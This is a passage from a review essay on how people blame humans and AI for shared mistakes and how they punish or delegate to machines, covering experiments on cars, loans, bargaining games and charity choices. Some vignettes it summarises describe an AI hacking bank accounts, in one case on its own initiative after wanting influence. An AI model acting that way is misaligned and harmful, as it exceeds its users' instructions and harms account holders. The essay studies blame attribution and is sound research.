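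*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) compared people who differed only in how much control they had. According to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, 454 Americans in one of its surveys read about a fully autonomous car that mistakenly injured a child. Some were told that the car had a manual mode and others that it did not. Participants blamed the human more when the car had a manual mode, even if the option to take control was only theoretical.

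Participants also saw that human as more of a cause of the injury and thought more about what the human could have done differently. Both judgements were correlated with higher blame, but the correlation cannot show that they caused it. The finding that manual mode increases blame is more secure than this explanation, because the experimenters varied the mode directly.

Researchers at TU Delft found that people assign most of the blame to the driver of an automated vehicle even when she could not reasonably have avoided the crash, according to ioplus' *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid*. People may not check whether the driver could realistically have used her control.

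### A shared mistake at a bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that working with an AI can leave a person with more blame than working with another person, in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies with 1,801 participants, they described a bank employee who assessed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which partner had caused it.

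Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (entirely the partner) to 100 (entirely the employee). In some studies they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else:

| Study | Employee | Mistake | Share with human partner | Share with AI partner | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 40.8 | 47.8 | 0.24 |
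| 2 (602 people) | Someone else | Falsified client finances | 51.4 | 64.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Someone else | Filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Participant | Loans clients could not repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 45.3 | 55.6 | 0.46 |

In all six comparisons, participants assigned the employee a larger share of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 13 points. They did so even when they were the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. The severity of the mistake made no significant difference. Study 1 provides the weakest evidence (p = 0.036), and its participants still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

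The slider measures how people divide responsibility, not how much blame they assign in total. Suppose observers give a two-person team 100 points of blame, 55 of them to the employee. If they blame machines less and give a human–AI team only 80 points, a 64 percent share for the employee comes to 51 points, so she receives slightly less blame despite her larger share. Using a similar scale, Leib and colleagues found that people who followed AI advice received a slightly larger share but the same punishment.

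Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people see an AI as less free to choose because it works within instructions and limits that others set. People therefore assume that the human was the one who could question or overrule the decision. In the second study, participants rated the employee's autonomy relative to the partner's at about 71 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and 53 when it was another person. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI partner raised the employee's share, or about 44 percent.

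The results did not support two other explanations. An AI partner did not threaten participants' sense of self-worth significantly more than a human partner did, and participants who did feel threatened took less responsibility. Participants rated the AI as having less of a mind than the human partner, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

The test of autonomy is less convincing than it looks because participants rated autonomy right after responsibility, on the same kind of slider with the same two parties at its ends, so some may have given similar answers to both. They rated mind on a different scale that concerned only the partner, which made a correlation with responsibility less likely. A stronger test would tell some participants that the AI had authority to approve loans and that the human had to follow its decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest varying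 such cues in future research. They did not register their predictions in advance, and every story was about a bank.

Even so, an effect this consistent counts against the idea that machines offer special protection from blame. If a manager and a program make a mistake together, observers are likely to give her a larger share of the blame than if she had made it with a consultant.

### Choosing the harm

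The bank-hacking stories in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* made it clear who had decided what. The AI broke into the accounts in all three stories below, but the user's part in the decision varied. About 50 people judged each story, rating how far each party caused the loss and could have foreseen it:

| What the user did | User as cause | AI as cause | User could foresee | AI could foresee |
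|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the AI to hack the accounts | 82.0 | 62.2 | 81.0 | 51.9 |
| Asked only for money | 50.9 | 79.5 | 42.3 | 68.9 |
| Only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign | 48.0 | 78.1 | 41.3 | 69.3 |

Blame for the user followed the same pattern. People usually see the party closest to an outcome as its main cause. Here the AI always acted last, but participants saw it as the main cause only when it had chosen to hack.

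In the third story, the user gave the AI no instruction. The AI developed a wish for influence on its own and decided that it needed money. Participants still blamed this user as much as one who had asked the AI to make money.

When the researchers swapped the roles, participants rated the same conduct as more causal when a human did it than when an AI did. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders was rated 84.4 as a cause, compared with 62.2 for an AI that hacked them on a human's orders. Participants also thought a human who gave the order could foresee the result better than an AI that gave it (81.0 against 64.8).

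The swapped stories also allow a rough comparison with people who did the harm themselves. Someone who decided to hack the accounts after an AI had merely suggested making money received 93.8 points of blame. Someone who ordered an AI to do the hacking received 86.7, only about 7 points less.

In the story where the AI's developer had ignored its own safety test, participants thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm than the user who ordered the hacking (80.8 against 71.3), but they blamed the user more (87.5 against 77.8). They may have cared more about the user's intention than about the developer's knowledge.

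When the user asked only for money, adding a careless developer to the story reduced the user's blame from 49.7 to 36.4. People may therefore hold a user responsible for an AI's conduct partly because there is no other human in the story to blame.

### When the AI absorbs the blame

*AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) found the opposite in conversations on a messaging app with smart replies, the short ready-made answers that software suggests. Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication* reports that the research involved 113 students. When a conversation went badly, participants gave the AI some of the responsibility that they would otherwise have given to the other person.

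Hohenstein and Jung suggest that participants saw the AI as coercing the other person, which would explain why they excused someone who could have ignored the suggestions and typed a reply. The sample was small, and a failed conversation is a much milder harm than a death or a lost job. Participants were also judging someone they had been talking to, and may have wanted a reason to think well of that person.

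Joo's South Korean study of humanlike AI, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, also found that blame can shift from humans to an AI.

### Do control and foreseeability explain the difference?

A person has control if she chose the harmful act or could have prevented it, and the harm is foreseeable if she could have expected it. If these two things decide who gets the blame, a machine should protect people who could neither prevent nor expect what it did, and expose people who could. The table compares who had control in the main experiments:

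| Case | Who acted last | Who could have intervened | Who set the goal | Which way blame moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drives, human is backup, both err (Awad and Levine) | Human | Human | Not stated | To the human, compared with the car |
| Human drives, car is backup, both err (Awad and Levine) | Car | Car | Not stated | To the human, compared with the car |
| Car wrongly overrides the human (Awad and Levine) | Car | Nobody | Not stated | To the car, compared with the human |
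| Autonomous car has a manual mode (Arnestad and colleagues) | Car | Human, in theory | Not stated | To the human, compared with no manual mode |
| Employee and AI assess loans (Nyilasy and colleagues) | Not stated | Not stated | Bank | To the human, compared with a human partner |
| User orders the hacking (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI*) | AI | Nobody after the order | User, who also chose the method | To the user, compared with the AI |
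| User asks only for money (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI*) | AI | Nobody after the request | User, but the AI chose the method | To the AI, compared with the user |
| User only mentions wanting money (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI*) | AI | Nobody | AI | To the AI, compared with the user |
| Software suggests replies (Hohenstein and Jung) | Other person | Other person | The people talking | To the AI, compared with no AI |

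Acting last does not predict who gets the blame. The AI or car acted last in six of the nine cases, and blame moved to the human in three of those six. Being the backup driver, who has the last chance to prevent the crash, also had no consistent effect in Awad and Levine's five studies. It lowered blame by about 7 points in one study and changed it by less than 2 points in the other four.

Who set the goal is a poor guide to blame too, because the user in the hacking stories set the same broad goal whether the order mentioned hacking or only money. Who chose the harmful method mattered much more. Participants blamed the user more when the user chose it, and the AI more when the AI did.

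Control explains most of the results in the table. The driver with a manual mode seems to have had a chance to prevent the injury, and the user who ordered the crime chose it. In the loan studies, participants weren't told who had control, but they assumed the human had more. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), which used a mushroom-picking game with AI advice, also found that blame for each party depended on its perceived duty and capacity to prevent the harm. People blamed themselves more if they thought they could have spotted the AI's mistake.

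Foreseeability is harder to separate from control. The user who ordered the hacking both chose the harm and expected it, so we cannot tell from the hacking stories which mattered more. The developer story partly separates them, and there the party with more foresight received less blame.

Several results fit neither explanation well. The TU Delft drivers could not reasonably have avoided their crashes, and the user who only mentioned wanting money did nothing to make the AI commit a crime. The person who sent a suggested reply had complete control over it but received less blame.

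One explanation is that people respond to perceived control, which can differ from real control. They may imagine that a driver could have grabbed the wheel in time, or that software pushed someone into sending a message. This explanation may be true, but it is hard to disprove if researchers measure perceived control by asking people who have already decided whom to blame, because they may overstate how much control that person had. The manual-mode experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters decided who had the option to take control. No experiment here varies foreseeability alone.

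The manager in the layoffs example decided to lay off ten people, received the list before anyone lost a job, and could have removed a name. Observers who judge by control would so put most of the blame on her, unless they think she could not have known about the sick leave. If the program had sent the dismissal notices itself and she could not have stopped it, the manual-mode result suggests they might blame her less for the mistake. They could still blame her for giving up the power to correct it, but neither the car stories nor the loan studies tested this.

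## Do victims retaliate less when a machine decided?

Most of the people who judged the drivers, bank employees and hackers were onlookers. The dismissed workers in the layoffs example are victims, and they can retaliate by suing the company or warning others not to work there. Victims may react differently from onlookers. They bear the loss, so they have more reason to be angry, and retaliation can express anger as well as blame. But they also have their own interests to protect, and retaliating usually takes time or money.

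Self-interest can make victims milder than onlookers. In *Double Standards*, Croson and Konow (2007) had one person divide $10 with another. Then either the recipient or a third party paid a fixed fee divided another $20 between the same two people. Recipients responded less to the first person's kindness or unkindness than third parties did, which Croson and Konow attribute to self-interest. But in two experiments described in *Rejecting unfairness*, people turned down unfair offers as often on behalf of someone else as for themselves.

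The evaluators in Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment had lost a bonus, so they were victims too. They were slightly kinder to students who had used a machine, but the experiment was small. Bargaining games provide much more evidence about how victims respond to machines.

### Turning down an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deny the proposer $8, so rejection is a kind of costly punishment by the victim. Responders often reject offers of less than 40 percent of the sum, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game*.

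Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, tested whether responders object to an unequal division or to the person who proposed it. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when a computer had generated them at random than when another participant had chosen them. The money was the same either way, so part of their objection must have been to the proposer's choice. But nobody in this experiment had decided to leave the division to chance, so responders had no delegator to blame, unlike the receivers in Zurich, who punished dictators for rolling a die.

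In a 2003 experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, summarised in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, responders rejected unequal offers from a person more often than those from a computer. They still rejected many of the computer's offers, although no person would have received the larger share.

The difference in how often people reject unfair offers from humans and from computers is not very large or reliable. *I'm Worth More than That* reports an experiment in which 44 people rejected 55 percent of unfair offers. They rejected somewhat more of the human offers than the computer ones (p = 0.06). They also said unfair offers made them angrier when they came from a person, and this difference was clearer (p < 0.01). So people may say they are angrier at a person without giving up much more money to punish them.

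In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, 51 participants rejected more unfair offers from people than from a computer (p = 0.04). This gap was significantly larger for unfair offers than for fair ones in the researchers' first interaction test (p = 0.03), but not in a test better suited to yes-or-no decisions (p = 0.13). So participants may have been slightly more inclined to reject offers from people in general, fair or unfair.

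Responders may reject fewer offers from a computer because they reject offers to reduce what the proposer earns, and a computer earns nothing. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, support this explanation. They compared the ultimatum game with a version in which the proposer kept the money even if the responder rejected the offer, and found that very few people rejected offers in that version.

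Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, argue that anger alone can lead people to reject unfair offers. They cite an experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues in which people rejected such offers even when this increased the inequality and they had no way to send the proposer a message. Anger would also explain why responders reject some computer offers. Anger and the desire to reduce someone's earnings probably both play a part, but they predict different responses to automation. Victims who want to reduce someone's earnings should stop retaliating if nobody profits from the machine's decision, while angry victims may retaliate anyway.

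More recent experiments with AI do not consistently show that victims are more lenient towards machines. In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, people played 21 rounds and rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than those from a person. Some may have hoped that repeated rejections would teach the AI to offer more, a motive they would not have in a single-round game.

Unfair treatment by an AI may also change how victims respond to unfairness by other people. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 people in total. People who had received an unfair allocation from an AI were less likely to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision than people who had received one from a human. The paper found that people blamed the AI less and then had less desire to punish injustice. The experiments measured whether people would pay to punish,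 but the people they could punish had nothing to do with the AI.

### When a person profits from the machine's offer

A machine whose earnings go to nobody cannot shield anyone from blame, because there is no delegator. In the layoffs example, the company saves the workers' wages whether a manager or a program chooses whom to lay off. Experiments in which a person benefits from the machine's earnings are therefore more relevant.

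Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, recruited 78 people, mostly students, at the University of Osaka. Pairs of players divided 100 points, which the experimenters converted into real money. A player who rejected an offer could make a counteroffer, but the points lost value with each delay. Some participants bargained with each other and some with an AI system, GPT-5.4. In one condition the AI's points paid nobody, and in another they could determine a different participant's payment. The table covers opening offers that gave the responder fewer than 50 points:

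| Who made the offer | Who could earn the proposer's points | Unfair offers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | That participant | 102 | 85.3% |
| AI | Nobody | 129 | 86.0% |
| AI | A different participant | 126 | 97.6% |

Responders accepted unfair offers from the AI and from people about equally often when nobody was paid for the AI's points. They accepted more when someone could be paid for them.

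The person who stood to receive the AI's points had not chosen to use the AI and had no influence on its offer, so rejecting the offer would have taken money from a bystander. The result suggests that people retaliate less when doing so would hurt an innocent person. It does not mean that AI protects the people who use it, because someone who chooses to use it, such as a company that automates its layoffs, is not an innocent bystander.

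Responders also rejected 18 offers in the condition where the AI's points paid nobody. The AI almost always offered 40 points. After a rejection, the responder's points were worth only 40 percent as much, so even a counteroffer in which she kept all 100 would have earned her no more than accepting. These responders gave up money to reject a machine's offer when nobody else lost anything, which fits anger better than a wish to reduce someone's earnings.

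Each condition had only 26 participants, who each responded to about five opening offers. The simple comparison of acceptance rates treats every decision as if a different person had made it, but a few stubborn players could have produced most of the 18 rejections. Fu and colleagues reached the same conclusions after adjusting for offer size and personal characteristics.

Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues also found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but participants were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings benefited a person. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people regain some concern for others when a person stands to gain.

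*For What It's Worth* describes a situation closer to moral cover, in which an autonomous AI made offers on behalf of a human proposer who did nothing. The 480 participants included responders who could choose to bargain with this AI, with a person, or with a person who had an AI adviser. Fu and colleagues report that most chose a human opponent, and many did so even when it cost them money. People who can avoid a delegator's machine may therefore do so before it has treated them badly.

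### Norms for a machine that acts for someone

People may punish a delegator less if they find her machine's unfair offers more acceptable, or if they think it is wrong to retaliate against such offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested both ideas with 2,658 participants.

Participants rated how socially appropriate each action was and could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer. This method measures what participants believe others approve of, rather than their own opinions. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

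In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person had made the division, and half that a person had delegated it to a language model. In the second, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the proposer was a language model instead of a person:

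| Amount for the other player (out of 10) | Change in approval of the division | Change in approval of rejecting the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 7 | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

Participants rated a selfish division as less appropriate when a language model had made it on someone's behalf. This counts against the idea that delegation provides moral cover, although the differences were small on a scale that spans two points. Ratings of the equal split also fell by about 0.2 points, roughly as much as ratings of an offer of 4 and twice as much as ratings of an offer of nothing. Much of the disapproval therefore seems to be about using a language model for such a decision, regardless of how it divides the money. Gogoll and Uhl's observers also disapproved of people who delegated to a machine.

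This disapproval did not extend to retaliation. Participants thought rejecting a low offer was about equally appropriate whether the offer came from a language model or a person, and none of the differences for offers below half was statistically significant. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected participants to approve more of rejecting the language model's low offers. They conclude that people dislike ungenerous machines but do not want to punish someone more heavily for delegating the decision to one.

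Participants thought it more appropriate to reject offers above half when a language model had made them. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a language model should not give away too much of its user's money. Responders in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, however, rejected generous offers less often when they came from an AI than from a person. One reason for the difference may be that what people think others consider appropriate differs from what they do when their own money is at stake.

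No participant in these two experiments had received an unfair offer, so they were onlookers describing a norm. In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, summarised by Niszczota and Antoniou, people demanded a higher minimum share before accepting an offer made by a language model. They did so even though demanding more increased their risk of earning nothing, which suggests that victims may be harsher towards a delegator who uses a language model.

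### Bargaining with players labelled as AI

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found that players also treated an opponent worse for being an AI. Groups of three had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start and lost value over time. Groups played ten rounds, one of which was chosen at random to determine each player's bonus.

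The experimenters labelled each player Human or AI, and players saw the other two players' labels but not their own. Some participants read that the AI players acted independently, and others read that a person might have delegated decisions to the AI players. In fact, all the players were people, and the experimenters told participants the truth afterwards.

Because people played every position, including those labelled as AI, any difference in earnings between the labels had to come from how other players reacted to the label, not from an AI system's skill or style of bargaining. However, participants might not have believed the labels, and about 9 percent said at the end that they had doubted whether the AI players were really AI. The results also cannot show how people would respond to the behaviour of a real AI system.

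| Result in groups with both labels | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when included | £1.00 | £0.87 |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less. Other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 percent of the gap to the smaller payments that AI players received when they were included.

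The gap was almost the same whether the AI players supposedly acted independently (£0.160) or for a person (£0.148). However, the estimate of the difference is imprecise enough that delegation could have reduced the gap by about half or increased it by a similar amount. Mentioning that a person might be behind the AI therefore had no clear effect on how generous or hostile other players were.

Retaliation does not explain the whole gap. In their first proposals, players already offered less to opponents labelled as AI, and the gap showed no clear trend over the ten rounds. If they had been punishing the AI players for earlier unfairness, the gap should have grown as grievances accumulated. Players seem to have thought from the start that an AI deserved less, or would accept less. Participants in Fu and colleagues' study also offered an AI about 3.5 points out of 100 less than they offered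 a person.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined 146 studies and found that people behave less prosocially towards artificial agents than towards people and hold them less responsible. The review covers research published up to February 2024, so it includes few studies of recent language models. Treating a machine less generously can harm the person it represents, even if people also blame the machine less when it treats them badly. A manager who sends an AI to negotiate redundancy payments might face tougher demands than if she negotiated herself.

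### Angry customers and workers

Outside the laboratory, victims can rarely reduce an offender's payment directly, but customers can complain or buy from someone else. Researchers usually measure this kind of retaliation by asking people how they would feel about a company after reading about an incident.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) compared reactions to a company whose mistake had harmed consumers. People responded less negatively to the brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had made the mistake. They thought the algorithm had less of a mind and held it less responsible. They responded more harshly when the algorithm seemed more humanlike.

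Leo and Huh (2020), in *Who gets the blame for service failures?*, found that people held a robot less responsible than a human employee for the same failure because they thought the robot had less control over the task. But they held the company more responsible when a robot had failed. Bigman and colleagues' studies of biased hiring also found that a machine could attract less blame without consistently protecting the company that used it.

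The two studies measured different things. A customer can hold a company fully responsible for an error and still like the brand, perhaps because the error seems less malicious. Both studies relied mainly on self-reports, so neither provides strong evidence about whether customers would pay more or go without a service to retaliate.

*Shifting Blame?* did measure costly behaviour, although the delegate was a person and the participants were mostly students, not workers. Garofalo and Rott studied how people respond when someone else delivers a decision-maker's bad news, such as a consultant announcing a company's dismissals. They used the Zurich division of money, with €20 for four people, but the decision-maker always chose the split herself. Either she or a spokesperson then told the two receivers what she had chosen.

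The messenger had to choose between two prepared messages. For an unfair split, one expressed regret and the other said that the decision-maker needed the money and that the receivers would have done the same. A receiver could then pay €1 to take up to €3.50 each from the decision-maker and the messenger.

When receivers could punish the two separately, 45 percent paid to punish after the decision-maker announced an unfair split and 66 percent did so after a spokesperson announced it. Using a spokesperson therefore backfired. Garofalo and Rott argue that receivers were reacting to the message and not to the messenger, because spokespersons chose to express regret much more often than decision-makers did:

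| Who announced the unfair split | Punished after a message of regret | Punished after a message of need |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 6 of 8 (75%) | 23 of 56 (41%) |
| Spokesperson | 33 of 48 (69%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

Overall, 70 percent of receivers punished after a message of regret and 44 percent after a message of need. The researchers suggest that receivers saw the apology as an attempt to shift blame. A second version of the game supports this explanation. Receivers there had to punish the decision-maker and the spokesperson equally, so neither could shift blame to the other, and the message made no significant difference.

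The evidence that the messenger did not matter is weaker. Only eight receivers heard regret from a decision-maker, and only 14 heard a message of need from a spokesperson. Among those who heard a message of need, punishment was 16 percentage points more common when the message came from a spokesperson. That difference could be due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect.

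Software that announces dismissals could provoke a similar reaction, especially if it sends an apology it cannot mean. It could instead provoke less anger, because people may not suspect a program of trying to protect itself. Garofalo and Rott's design could test this if a program replaced the spokesperson, leaving receivers only the decision-maker to punish.

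## Do decision-makers use machines to shed responsibility?

A manager who lets a program choose whom to dismiss may hope that other people will punish her less or that she will feel less guilty. Fear of punishment is a strong motive for delegating to humans, since the Zurich dictators delegated about three times as often when receivers could punish them. It explains less about why people delegate to machines. Feier and colleagues' students did not clearly prefer the algorithm to a person, although others treated them slightly more kindly when they used it.

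Researchers can test whether people delegate only to avoid punishment by making sure that nobody can punish them. People who still delegate must have another reason, such as relief from guilt, protection from regret or less effort. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in economic games delegated an average of 41 percent of their decisions to a language model when the other players could not tell whether they faced a person or the model. Delegating secretly gives people no excuse to offer others, but these participants may simply have wanted to save effort.

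### A choice between two charities

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) is the largest test of whether people prefer machines for moral decisions, with 5,639 people across two experiments. In the first, 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, chose between a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, which would buy vitamin A for seven children. As in the trolley problem, there was a default: the malaria donation went ahead unless the participant switched to the other one within 20 seconds. Hüholt and Szech paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

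Before choosing, half the participants could hand the decision to another participant, whose own choice would then count, and half could hand it to an AI. Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. Participants' own payment did not depend on the choice, and nobody judged them for it, so they could not have delegated to avoid punishment.

In Hüholt and Szech's first experiment, 17 percent of participants delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 percent when it was a person. In the second, whose samples matched the German and American populations on age and gender, and the American population on ethnicity too, the figures were 27.8 percent and 18.32 percent. Hüholt and Szech also tested whether people delegated less to a person because they didn't want to burden someone. In a further sample of 592 Americans, 18.6 percent delegated to an AI, 11.0 percent to a person,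 and 11.6 percent to a person when told that the person had already chosen and would have nothing more to do.

Most people in every group kept the decision, so the experiments show that people are more willing to delegate to a machine than to a stranger, not that they are eager to give up moral choices. The preference for the machine also depends on the setting. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reports that in Gogoll and Uhl's trust-game experiment, only 27 percent delegated to the algorithm and 73 percent to a person.

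The donation task also differs from most harmful decisions because either choice helps children. To make it more like a choice between harms, Hüholt and Szech told half of the students that each charity already had a donation voucher and asked them to choose which voucher to destroy. The researchers expected this to make the AI especially attractive as a scapegoat, but delegation to the AI hardly changed (17.7 percent when giving, 16.2 percent when destroying). Delegation to a person rose from 4.5 to 9.0 percent, which if anything narrowed the AI's lead, though the rise could be chance (p = 0.077).

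### What delegators said about their reasons

Hüholt and Szech asked the students to explain their decision in their own words. If people use AI to shed responsibility, those who delegated to it should mention responsibility at least as often as those who delegated to a person. Of those who delegated to AI, 19 percent mentioned it, compared with 44 percent of those who delegated to a person. Few people delegated, so the table gives the number of people behind each percentage. Some gave more than one reason.

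| Reason for delegating | Delegated to a person (27 people) | Delegated to the AI (68 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 1 | 30 |
| The choice was hard or they had no clear preference | 14 | 22 |
| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 12 | 13 |
| They had too little information | 5 | 7 |

About 3 percent of the 400 people offered each delegate used it and named responsibility as a reason, so the desire to hand over responsibility was about equally common in both groups. The AI also attracted people who said it would make a better decision.

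Taken at face value, this counts against the idea that people use machines as moral cover, because these people were delegating to what they believed was a better judge. They had no particular evidence that the AI was better. The instructions gave no information about its quality, and it was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. But the belief was not absurd, since some students thought the right answer depended on how many lives each dollar would save, which a computer could plausibly calculate.

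Hüholt and Szech think many people adopted the belief that the AI knows more because it was convenient. Someone who hands a moral choice to an AI can use that belief as a justification, while someone who hands it to a stranger has no obvious justification except not wanting to make the choice. Not knowing how good the machine is gives people this moral wiggle room. On this reading, people mention responsibility less often with an AI because they have a better justification to offer.

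The reasons that people gave in the second experiment offer some support for this. Choosing from a list, delegators picked "better decision" more often for the AI but picked handing over responsibility about equally often for both delegates, so the large gap from the first experiment did not recur. They were also more likely to admit to handing over responsibility when the decision was hypothetical, which suggests that people find the motive embarrassing when the decision has real consequences. Stated reasons are weak evidence either way, and Hüholt and Szech treat them as rationalisations.

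### When the donation was real

A better test is to vary how much responsibility people have and observe what they do. In the second experiment, half of the participants faced the same choice as before, with a real payment for one in ten. The other half only said whether they would delegate, and no donation followed. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more often when the donation is real.

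| | Hypothetical donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated to the AI | 25.9% | 29.7% |
| Delegated to a person | 20.7% | 15.9% |
| Rating of AI's moral ability (1 to 5) when the AI was on offer | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Rating of AI's moral ability (1 to 5) when a person was on offer | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Real consequences made people more willing to delegate to the AI (p = 0.036) and less willing to delegate to a person (p = 0.003), and the interaction was highly significant. Hüholt and Szech predicted the increase for the AI but not the decrease for people. The two effects cancelled out, so overall delegation was no higher when the donation was real. They suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves when the alternative is leaving the decision to another person.

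The paper describes delegation to the AI as 40 percent less likely in hypothetical decisions. That figure is the interaction effect, which combines a fall in delegation to the AI with a rise in delegation to people. The odds of delegating to the AI were only about 17 percent lower when the donation was hypothetical.

Participants' ratings of how well AI could make moral decisions followed the same pattern. They rose with real consequences only among people who could delegate to an AI (interaction p = 0.006). Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, their earlier opinions of AI cannot explain the difference. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raise their opinion of a machine when it gives them a useful excuse. They found a similar rise in how much people attributed feelings to AI, from 1.70 to 1.83, but no rise for thinking and planning.

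The effect is small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and average ratings stayed below the middle of the scale. Participants may also have reasonably inferred that an AI a university trusts to direct real donations is more competent than one in an imaginary story, which would raise both the ratings and the delegation without any self-deception. Telling both groups exactly how the AI worked would help to separate these explanations.

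People who delegated said they felt less responsible, and Hüholt and Szech report a larger drop for the AI than for a person. On a five-point scale that combined how responsible people felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how far they felt a moral duty to decide, the averages from their regression are these:

| | Decided themselves | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on offer | 3.97 | 3.21 | 0.76 |
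| AI on offer | 4.13 | 3.13 | 1.00 |

Those who delegated to the AI scored only 0.08 points lower than those who delegated to a person. The gap between people who delegated and people who kept the decision was larger with the AI mostly because those who kept it scored higher when the AI was available. The AI may have attracted more of the people who cared less about deciding, leaving a more conscientious group behind. The ratings also cannot show whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who felt less responsible were more likely to delegate.

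The closest evidence on layoffs comes from an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider, which Hüholt and Szech summarise. In a fictional layoff decision, people acting on their own behalf were keener to delegate to AI than people acting for someone else. Interviews suggested that the main reason was relief from responsibility.

### Paying in time to bring in ChatGPT

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) tested whether a machine makes it easier to be selfish. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for the payment. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer and had no practical benefit. About 35 percent did it anyway, and they gave the recipient significantly less.

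Participants in a control condition could involve an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT, under the same rules. The program put the same distance between giver and recipient, but people would be less likely to see it as an agent that could share responsibility. Participants who held ChatGPT more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used ChatGPT to make keeping the money feel less wrong.

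Participants who involved ChatGPT gave less than those who did not, and this does not seem to be simply because selfish people chose to use it. Participants decided for themselves whether to involve ChatGPT, and prosocial participants, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to do so. If that were the only difference between the two groups, ChatGPT users would probably have given more.

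A general measure of generosity cannot detect a subtler kind of self-selection. Two people may be equally generous in general, but one of them may want to keep the money this time and feel uneasy about it, which gives her a reason to use ChatGPT as cover. Her wish to keep the money would explain both why she involved ChatGPT and why she gave so little, and she might have given just as little without ChatGPT.

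Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone offered ChatGPT with everyone offered the program, including those who declined, provided that the offers were assigned at random. This comparison dilutes the effect, however. If ChatGPT led each of its users to give $1 less, and 35 percent of the people offered it used it, the group's average would fall by only 35 cents, which would take a large sample to detect.

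Other experiments have found that delegating can make people more generous. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, reported first results from a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis in which participants controlled an AI's behaviour by setting its rules, goals, training data or prompt. In the dictator game, participants made more prosocial choices through the AI than when they decided directly, but delegating reduced cooperation in three games that reward it. Participants were more likely to delegate again when doing so had earned them more money, which suggests that their reasons were more strategic than moral. An older experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, also found more prosocial behaviour among people who delegated.

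### When people do not choose the machine

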